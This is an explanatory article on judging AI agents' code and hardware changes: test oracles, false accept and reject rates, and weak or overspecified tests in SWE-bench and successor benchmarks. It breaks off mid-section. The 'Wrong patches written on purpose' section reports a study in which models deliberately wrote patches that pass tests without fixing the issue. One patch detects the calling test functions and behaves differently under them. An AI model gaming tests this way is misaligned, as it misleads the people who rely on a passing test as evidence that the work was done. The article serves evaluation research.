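# How to judge code and hardware designs written by AI agents

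## What makes a change correct, and who or what can say so?

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It takes a request in ordinary words, such as a bug report or a circuit description, and returns a change to a program or chip design. Researchers who compare agents, and developers who train them by rewarding good work, need to judge thousands of changes at a time, so they usually use a program to decide whether each change is correct. Most requests have many correct answers, and nobody can list them all in advance. Software testing and hardware verification faced this difficulty long ago with human engineers' work, and the methods for judging agents' changes come from those fields.

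### Why a stored answer is not enough

A toy task is enough to show this. A function must take a whole number n, 1 or greater, and return the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. Here are three attempts in Python:

```python
def total_a(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s += i
    return s

def total_b(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

def total_c(n):
    return int(n * (n + 1) / 2)
```

`total_a` adds the numbers one by one, and `total_b` uses the formula taught in school. Both are right for every n. `total_c` is wrong, though the fault is easy to overlook. In Python, a single slash produces a floating-point number, which holds only about sixteen digits exactly, so large results lose their last digits. For n = 200,000,001, it returns 20,000,000,300,000,000, which is one too low.

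Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) stores `total_b` as its reference solution, a known correct answer, and grades other solutions by comparing their text with it. Requiring an exact match would reject `total_a`, which is also correct. Scoring by similarity would be worse, because it would rank the faulty `total_c` above `total_a`.

A program's resemblance to a reference solution does not reliably show whether it is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small Python problems by hand and scored their model's solutions with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The researchers instead graded the solutions by running tests, about eight per problem.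 Research on generated hardware code has also moved from measuring resemblance towards running the design, according to the review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025).

A patch (a set of edits to existing code) that is identical to the developer's own fix is as good as that fix. But as Nafis (2026) points out in *Decided or Open?*, checking for a match recognises only one right answer and leaves the others unjudged. The number of other right answers depends on the task. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) examined 177 correct patches that automatic repair tools had produced for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and found that 45 of them (25.4%) differed in syntax from the developer's version. Differences were more common where the developer's patch was large. Agents that rewrite several files at once probably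 differ from the developer's version even more often, though this is an extrapolation.

### The same difficulty in a circuit

A digital circuit computes with signals that are either 0 or 1. Some of its parts are pure logic, like an adder, whose output depends only on its current inputs. Other parts are registers, small memories that hold a value until the next tick of the clock. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate and synchronizes the circuit. At each tick, every register stores the value computed by the logic that feeds it. Engineers usually describe circuits at the register-transfer level (RTL), where they name the registers and write the logic that updates them in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. A Python function doesn't specify timing, but RTL has to set out which part of the computation happens in which clock cycle, as *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues,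 2026) explains.

Before the chip is manufactured, engineers run the RTL in a simulator, a program that computes what the registers and outputs would hold after each tick. The testbench is the code that drives the simulation. It feeds in sequences of input signals, called stimulus, records the outputs and checks them against expected values. An engineer may type in these values, or they may come from a reference model, an independent and usually simpler program that predicts the outputs from the same inputs.

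Suppose a circuit must output 1 in clock cycles 4, 8, 12 and so on after a reset, and 0 in all others. One engineer builds a two-bit counter that repeatedly counts from 0 to 3, with logic that outputs 1 when the count is 3. Another connects four one-bit registers in a ring, puts a 1 in the first, moves it one place each cycle, and uses the last register as the output. The ring uses two more bits of memory than the counter but needs no arithmetic. The two descriptions share almost no lines, but their outputs match in every cycle.

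If a looser request asks only for "a pulse once every four cycles", a design that gives its first pulse immediately after reset is also correct. A testbench that compares it with the counter cycle by cycle will still fail it. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues built their system to address this problem, because real specifications often leave open how many cycles a result may take, and the design that a cycle-by-cycle check rejects may take up less chip area.

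### Specification, test, oracle, verifier

So a change is correct if it meets its specification, the statement of what the program or design must do, even if it differs from a particular solution. A specification can be written in ordinary language or in logic. Agents mostly get ordinary language, which can leave some cases undefined. If the toy task had left out the words "1 or greater", somebody might ask for the total of −3. `total_a` would return 0 and `total_b` would return 3, and neither would be wrong, because the request would not define the total for negative numbers.

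Realistic tasks often have more than one correct output. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science problems from the question site Stack Overflow, includes requests for a plot that don't specify its colours, and requests for a hundred random samples, where even the reference solution gives different output on a second run. Exact comparison of outputs would reject correct programs in these cases, so expert annotators designed a check for each problem, sometimes using a statistical test.

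A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever determines if the observed behaviour is right or wrong. In the simplest test, the oracle is a number that somebody wrote down, as in "for n = 10, expect 55". A verifier is any procedure that takes an agent's output and returns a verdict or a score. The most common verifier is a suite of tests that must all pass. A grader includes the verifier and the scripts, machine and installed software that run it.

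### The oracle problem

Computers can generate millions of test inputs, and researchers have worked on clever ways to do this since the 1970s. Knowing what the program should do with each input is harder, and software testers call this the oracle problem. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. It divides the field into specified, derived and implicit oracles, and the case in which no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge.

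A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal statement of what must hold. For a sorting routine, the statement could be that each item in the output is no larger than the next, and that the output contains exactly the items of the input. A program can check both conditions after any run without knowing the sorted list beforehand. The hardware equivalent is an assertion, such as that every request on a bus receives an answer within eight cycles, which the simulator checks at every clock tick. These oracles are strong, but few projects have a formal specification, and those that do exist are abstract enough that matching them to concrete output takes extra work.

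Testers therefore often derive an oracle from the previous version of the program, its documentation or a second implementation. For example, they can use `total_a` as an oracle for `total_c` by running both on the same numbers and comparing the results. The hardware counterpart is the reference model. Testers can also use a known relation between outputs. The total of n minus the total of n − 1 must be n, so they can detect that `total_c` fails at 200,000,001 without knowing either correct total. A derived oracle also carries over accidental behavior from its source. Anyone who uses `total_b` as the oracle and includes −3 among the inputs will reject `total_a` for no good reason.

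Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the task. A crash is nearly always a fault, and so is a program that keeps allocating memory without releasing it. In a circuit, it is a fault for two blocks to wait forever for a signal from each other, whatever the circuit is for. Barr and colleagues add that there are exceptions, such as a tool for finding crashes, which is supposed to produce them. The larger limitation is that implicit oracles catch only blatant failures, so they miss the error in `total_c`, which runs smoothly but returns a wrong number.

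When no automatic oracle can check a change, a person has to judge it. A programmer reads the patch, or a hardware engineer studies a waveform, which is a chart of the circuit's signals over time. Barr and colleagues describe this situation as the normal one in industry, but only 56 of the 694 publications they surveyed dealt with it.

Human judgment is the last resort for deciding whether a change is correct, but it is slow, and reviewers can disagree. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgments on each. All five agreed on 118 patches. The developers did not maintain the projects, so some of the disagreement may reflect unwritten requirements, but an outside reviewer of an agent's patch is usually in the same position. The essay *The Oracle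 Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* makes the general point that oracles are "heuristic devices" that help people make decisions but sometimes lead to wrong ones.

### Passing the tests and meeting the requirement

Researchers on automatic program repair distinguish plausible patches from correct ones, and the distinction is worth adopting. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) calls a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". `total_c` is plausible under any suite whose inputs stay below a hundred million, and a tester would have little reason to try a larger input without already suspecting a bug.

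Suppose a faulty program gives wrong results on a share δ of the inputs, and a tester draws m inputs at random. The probability that all m tests miss the fault is (1 − δ)^m. If the program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will all miss the fault about 5% of the time. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives this calculation and treats it as reassuring, arguing that most real defects affect a sizeable share of the inputs. That may be true, but δ depends on the range the tester draws from. If the inputs run from 1 to 1,000,000, δ for `total_c` is exactly zero, and no number of tests from that range will find the fault.

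Relying on tests fails most obviously in security, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests left out. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the idea of plausibility to agents because a patch can pass every functional check and still leave a vulnerability in place or open a new one.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. *VeriInteresting* (2026) distinguishes hardware from ordinary code because a chip has to work for every input, while a simulation compares outputs on a limited set and can miss corner cases. Formal tools can prove that a design agrees with a trusted one for all inputs, but they need more computation and a trusted design must exist. Benchmarks tend to ignore the difference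 between passing a simulation and being correct when they report scores. *VHDLSuite* (2026), for example, counts a design as functionally correct if it passes the full simulation, although strictly this shows only that the design is plausible. Software has no general solution either, since no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

Tests can therefore show that a patch is wrong, but not that it is right, however many it passes. Nafis traces this observation to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A faulty grader can also fail a correct patch. Nafis searched an archive of machine-written Java patches for exact copies of the developer's fix, all of which should have passed. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced such copies, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's as failures. The apparatus that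 ran the patches caused these failures. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, inferring from a pass that a patch meets the requirement depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected results are valid, and the environment in which it ran. Adding tests helps with coverage but does not correct a wrong expected result.

### How much a pass is worth

A verifier makes a false accept when it passes a wrong output, and a false reject when it fails a correct one. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it makes no false accepts and complete if it makes no false rejects. They judge this against a ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Real oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so it is useful to know how often a verifier makes each error.

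The false accept rate, a, is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false reject rate, b, is the share of correct outputs that fail. Names vary between papers. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) calls a the "false-positive rate", and *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses "detection rate" for the chance that a suite exposes a given wrong solution, whose average over wrong solutions is 1 − a.

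A user wants to know how likely an output is to be correct once it has passed. That depends on both rates and on p, the share of all the agent's outputs that are correct.

The derivation is short. Correct outputs make up a share p of the total, and a share 1 − b of them pass, which contributes p(1 − b). Wrong outputs make up 1 − p, and a share a of them pass, which contributes (1 − p)a. The correct share among all passes is then

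p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

Take a verifier with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 and give it 1,000 outputs from agents of different ability, or from one agent on tasks of different difficulty:

| p | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Correct share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 33% |
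| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |

The verifier is the same in every row. At p = 0.5, a pass is decent evidence that the change is correct. At p = 0.1, two in three passes are wrong, and the pass rate, 27%, is nearly three times the true success rate. With these values of a and b, most passes are wrong when p is below about 18%.

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − b)/a, where a is the share of incorrect outputs that pass and b is the share of correct outputs that fail. Here the factor is 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. How far a pass can be trusted depends mainly on a, since halving a doubles the factor to 9, whereas halving b raises it only to 4.75.

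False rejects throw away good work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes test suites, written by language models, that pass only 4 to 44% of correct solutions. Nearly every solution they pass is correct, so someone who looked only at those would think the suites excellent. Reducing false accepts can also increase false rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, extra generated tests cut the mean false accept rate from 8.27% to 2.11% over 257 problems, but on 134 of those problems the stricter tests also failed some solutions known to be good.

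*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) measures both error rates for an automatically generated hardware testbench. When trusted designs were compared with themselves, the testbench falsely rejected them in 0.3% of cases. It caught 65% of the subtle errors planted in circuits with registers. With a = 0.35, b = 0.003 and p = 0.1, the formula gives only 24% of passing designs as correct, despite the low false rejection rate. The 0.3% figure also understates false rejections, because a design compared with itself never differs in structure or timing, so the measurement leaves out correct designs built another way.

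A verifier that works well on easy tasks is less trustworthy on hard ones, because p is lower there. The formula holds a and b fixed, but they can vary too. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, rejected 97% of submissions in which nothing had been done, but only 89% of those made by cutting or corrupting a reference solution. Wrong answers that resembled right ones passed more often. If a capable agent's failures on hard tasks are mostly near misses, which seems likely, a rises as p falls, and a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than the table suggests.

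## How often do tests accept a wrong code change?

Most measurements of false accepts among agents' patches come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from twelve open-source Python projects. Many later benchmarks grade patches the same way SWE-bench does.

### How a merged pull request becomes a graded task

Open-source projects keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests for features. A developer who has fixed one opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve. It usually contains tests as well as the repair. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe how this material becomes a task:

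1. The benchmark's builders take the project as it stood before the repair. The agent receives this version and the text of the issue.
2. They divide the pull request in two. The edits to the program become the reference solution, and the edits to test files become the test patch. The agent gets neither.
3. They run the tests with and without the reference solution. Tests that fail without it and pass with it are the fail-to-pass tests, which check that a patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken something that used to work.
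4. The grader starts a container, an isolated software environment with the library versions that the project needs. It adds the agent's patch and the test patch, runs the test files that the pull request changed, and searches the log for each test's result. The task counts as resolved if every test on both lists passes.

An agent's score is the share of tasks it resolves. Researchers often use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained tasks, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500. For Verified, OpenAI hired 93 professional developers to screen out tasks with vague issues or overly specific tests. The screening was mainly meant to prevent unfair failures, and reviewers have a harder time spotting a missing test than a bad one.

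*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the benchmark's weakness to the original purpose of its tests. Developers wrote them to confirm that one particular repair worked, but grading requires tests that can separate right from wrong among all the patches anyone might submit.

### A wrong patch that passed

One task is to fix an issue in seaborn, a plotting library. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and it should handle missing data. Suppose x is 1, 2, missing, 4 and y is 2, 4, 6, 8. The function should drop the third pair and fit the curve to the other three.

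An agent called IBM SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that removes missing values from each column separately. In this example, that leaves three x values and four y values, and the patched function stops with an error because the lengths differ. The patch passed the developers' test because both columns in that test had the same number of missing values, so their lengths still matched. The patch failed when Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test with missing values only in x.

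The same code can also mismatch values without raising an error. If x is 1, missing, 3, 4 and y is 2, 4, missing, 8, dropping the missing values leaves three in each column, so the length check passes. The function would then pair x = 3 with y = 4, which come from different rows, and draw a plausible curve through the wrong points.

The `PolyFit` test ran the faulty lines but never with an input that exposes them. The grader misses other faults because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed, and a patch can break behaviour that the project checks in other files. Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' existing test files on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something that worked under the reference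 solution.

Errors can also come from reading the test log. SWE-bench extracts results with short scripts that look for patterns in the text. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, so the script recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362". In *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues repaired the scripts and found errors in the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. The repair overturned 79 passes on Verified before they added any tests.

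### The earlier experience with program repair

Researchers on automatic program repair had met this problem about a decade earlier. Their tools generated variants of a faulty program and ran the tests on each until one passed. According to Wu and colleagues, Long and Rinard examined the candidate patches available to two such tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Many different edits can pass a small set of tests, but only a handful of them repair the program, so a tool that stops at the first passing candidate will usually pick a wrong one.

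Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 passing patches that tools had generated for Java bugs and judged 11 correct, according to Wang and colleagues. In a later collection of 1,988 passing patches from the tool PraPR, 83 (about 4%) were labeled correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of the passing patches they studied amounted to deleting the function that misbehaved. Some patches had not properly passed, because in the experiments on PHP the patched interpreter helped run its own tests.

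Researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the patch passes the tests used to create it but fails others. Smith and colleagues detected it by holding back a second set of tests, and found it in patches written by novice programmers as well as by machines.

These proportions don't carry over directly to coding agents. A language model proposes edits that resemble sensible repairs, and an agent on SWE-bench can't search against the benchmark's tests because it doesn't have them. But it can overfit to its own tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which one program wrote patches and another wrote tests to select and improve them. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 initial patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After rounds of revision guided by the generated tests, 251 patches passed those tests, and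 64 of these (25.5%) failed the withheld ones. The revisions added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated set.

### Adding tests to find the wrong patches

UTBoost was the first system to generate extra tests for SWE-bench automatically. GPT-4o read the issue and the code, chose where to add tests, and wrote them. The system then ran the new tests on the reference solution and an agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault.

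They found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 Lite tasks (7.7%) and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks (5.2%). Of the patches that had passed those tasks, 170 of 599 on Lite and 92 of 584 on Verified were wrong. The counts are lower limits because the method could examine only tasks that some agent had passed, about four in five on Verified. The new tests and the repaired scripts together changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two agents on Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

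Wang and colleagues looked for differences more directly with their tool PatchDiff, which shows a language model the agent's patch and the reference solution and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each test twenty times on both versions to exclude tests with erratic results. PatchDiff found a distinguishing test for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%), and 215 of those patches had passed the developers' full set of tests.

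But a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, two thirds of the sample, because the issue didn't specify which behaviour was correct.

One of the 22 came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, trying to create a point in the plane gave an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary, which violated an implicit requirement of the issue.

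One undecided case involved Matplotlib, another plotting library, which crashed when a user saved a figure object to a file. The reference solution and the agent's patch both fixed the crash, but only the reference solution let a loaded figure keep access to its canvas, the object that draws it. It was unclear from the issue whether a loaded figure should have that access.

From their sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. This counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

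### Automating the judgment

SWE-ABS, a later system from UTBoost's lead author, is designed to avoid tests that depend on details specific to the reference solution. GPT-5 writes tests for the code around the repair, then loosens any that seem tied to one implementation. It also creates subtly wrong patches that still pass, and writes more tests to reject them. Yu and colleagues ran the resulting tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. All 30 submissions changed rank, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. By the same measure, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 patches.

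Some of these rejections depend on debatable choices. The researchers read the new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, they required incidental features of the reference solution. The researchers corrected these tests by hand and included the results in their count. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

The researchers' leading example is also debatable. The task asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that omitted the conversion fail if the password is configured as a number. A maintainer would probably want the conversion, but it is less clear whether the request required it, since the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

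The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified. SWE-bench Pro is the harder benchmark, with a best agent score of 45.9%, so harder tasks evidently don't come with stronger tests.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, set out the underlying problem with three sets of behaviours. Let B(T) be what the original tests check, B(P) what the request requires, and B(G) everything the reference solution does. For a well-formed task they assume

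B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

A patch that passes the tests can be wrong only in behavior that the request specifies but the tests don't check. A patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong if the request doesn't specify the behavior in which they differ. Tests that require more than the request does cause correct patches to be rejected.

A system called TestJack has an agent read each passing patch, list the requirements in the request and write tests for those the patch may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then discards tests that the request doesn't justify, without using the reference solution to infer what is required. Writing tests after seeing the patch helps catch faults that nobody would anticipate. In one task, the original tests only compared the length of some compressed data with a baseline. A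 patch passed by cutting off the end of the data, which left a file that no program could decompress.

Yao and colleagues overturned 1,545 of 4,487 passes (34.4%) across five benchmarks, three of which were built specifically to avoid weak tests.

All these percentages are shares of passing patches. The false accept rate of the previous section is a different quantity, the share of wrong patches that pass. The studies allow a rough calculation of it if one assumes that every failed attempt was wrong and that every overturned pass deserved it:

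| Study | Attempts | Passes | Passes judged wrong | Share of passes | Implied false accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues | 1,500 | 877 | about 97 (estimate) | 11% | 13% |
| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | 15,000 | 11,041 | 2,184 | 20% | 36% |
| TestJack, Yao and colleagues | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34% | 26% |

In the SWE-ABS figures, more than a third of the wrong patches passed the original tests, although only a fifth of the passing patches were wrong. The leading agents' patches rarely fail, so the wrong patches that pass are a large share of all their wrong patches. The implied rates would be higher if some of the failing patches were correct, and lower if the new tests rejected some correct patches. The three studies used different agents, tasks and rules, so the rows don't show a trend over time.

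### Wrong patches written on purpose

The agents in these studies were presumably trying to resolve the issue. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many tasks would accept a wrong patch if a model deliberately tried to write one. This matters because a model rewarded for passing tests during training may come across such patches.

Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, a language model, received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and was told to pass the tests without solving the issue. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan then compared each patch that passed with the reference solution, first by text and then by behaviour on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. That model also marked which inputs the issue describes.

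The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced patches that passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of these its only passing patches matched the reference solution apart from trivial rewording. Excluding those three left 11 tasks. Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt of the reference solution and three times without it.

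| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference not shown | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column includes patches that may be legitimate alternatives. The third is stricter, because a patch that gives a different answer on a case from the issue is much more likely to be wrong, but it leaves out real faults such as the broken safeguard in SymPy. For the first attacker, a person also read the passing patches and labelled some as deliberate evasions on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), which is between the two measures.

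All three attackers faced the same tests, but the rate rose from 22% to 58% with a better model, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One of the passing patches checks whether either of two particular test functions is calling it and behaves differently if so. A patch that does this could pass almost any suite, however thorough. A skilled and persistent enough attacker might therefore bring the rate close to 100% even on good tests, so the rate means little without a description of the attacker and the number of attempts. The sample is also narrow, because the tasks came from the start of the dataset and belong to only two of its twelve projects.

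Across 134 public submissions, Rajan found that ordinary agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on others of the same rated difficulty. The gap was nearly as large for tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, honest or not, so it arises largely because some tasks are easier to pass. Weak tests had only a modest additional effect.

Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted on DeepSWE, one of the newer benchmarks that Yao and colleagues had also audited. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement in the instructions. Two models separately screened the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of them, or 0.9% of all the passing patches. Yao and colleagues had overturned 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes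 in their own sample.

The patches and models differed, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. But the 40% that behaved differently is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues overturned, so the researchers may have found similar differences and disagreed about which ones were errors. No person labelled any of Rajan's DeepSWE cases. Without judgments from people who know what those tasks require, the share of wrong patches among the passes could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

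## How often do tests reject a correct code change?

Many benchmark tasks have tests that check more than the request requires, although Yao and colleagues assumed that a well-formed task's tests would not. This happens because a developer who fixes a bug has to choose details that the bug report leaves open, such as the wording of an error message, the value a function returns when it has no sensible answer, or the name of a new helper function. The developer then writes a test with the finished code at hand, and the test often checks those details as well as the fix.

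On a benchmark, such a test fails any other fix that settled a detail differently. Researchers call these tests overspecified.

### A crash and the string "0-0-0"

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. Django's `SelectDateWidget` lets a visitor choose a year, month and day. If a request supplies a very large number for one of them, Python raises an `OverflowError` and the widget crashes. The only requirement in the issue, django-16667, is that the widget should not crash.

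For other impossible dates, such as 31 February 2023, the widget already returns the submitted values as text, "2023-2-31". An obvious repair is to do the same with the oversized number, which stops the crash. But the developer's fix returns "0-0-0", and the test accepts only that string, which does not appear in the issue. Neither string is a real date, so a form that checks its input should reject both.

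Other tests reject correct solutions that don't use a particular name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. A solution without a function of that name fails on the import, before any test checks its behaviour.

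Tests can also check for work that the task description leaves out. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed on the other two.

### OpenAI's two audits

In that audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

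OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct patches makes a task hard to pass, so such a sample will contain a larger share of faulty tests than the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues likewise say that the audit shows how tests go wrong, but that an estimate for all 500 tasks would need a representative sample. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, so if the reviewers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks have faulty tests, even if none of the 362 unexamined tasks do.

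GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. An overspecified test can therefore favour a model trained on the project's history over one that has only the issue to work from.

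OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes its tasks as checked by people and given enough context to be solvable. Each task adds written requirements and a list of interfaces to the issue, so the tests should check fewer details that the solver wasn't given.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits all 731 public tasks in Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgments, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also examined each flagged task in a parallel review, which counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

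"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests are too weak. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the broken share is 23% in the agent review and 25% in the engineers' review. In these remaining tasks, the tests demanded too much or the instructions omitted or misstated something. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed in detail, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

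### Asking whether a correct fix could fail

Expert reviews cost too much to repeat for every benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a narrower task. They asked each model to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The model then judged whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all of the fixes would pass the tests.

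The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, and their instructions included an invented example for each score:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour described, almost word for word | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | Something a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3. The test also tries −2.5. |
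| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error. The test demands one exact message. |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a name with an emoji crashes. The test calls a private function and expects "?" in place of the emoji. |

The judges saw the task description and the tests, but not the rest of the code or the reference solution. The lower of their two scores counted, so the study flagged a task only if both judges gave it 3 or 4.

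Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks with known answers. The overspecified ones were tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three of its reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes, and Pro tasks whose narrow tests other researchers had repaired. The sound ones were Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and at least 90% of the leading 30 submissions had solved, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu tuned the instructions on part of this collection and scored the judges on the remaining 206 tasks. The judges flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%).

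Both groups consist of clear cases, and the study did not measure accuracy on doubtful ones. The judges caught 78% of the known cases from Pro, compared with 97% of those from the original SWE-bench. No comparable set of sound Pro tasks exists, so the rate of wrong flags on Pro is unknown.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). Correcting for their measured errors barely changes the Verified figure. If they catch 89% of overspecified tasks and wrongly flag 4% of the others throughout Verified, the true share is (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%. The Pro figure is well above the 23 to 25% derived from OpenAI's audit, which a difference in standards could explain. OpenAI's investigator agents could look at the code, where an existing convention sometimes settles a detail, but the judges could not.

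The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks were flagged more often, but the gap exceeded 50 percentage points even among tasks that reviewers had rated as equally difficult. Overspecified tests would produce such a gap, though the judges might also have been responding to something else that makes a task hard.

### What happened when the tests were loosened

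Aggarwal and Hu therefore regraded patches that had already failed. From the top 30 submissions, they took the patches that failed only the tests for the new behaviour. The flagged tasks had 2,186 such patches, spread over 108 tasks.

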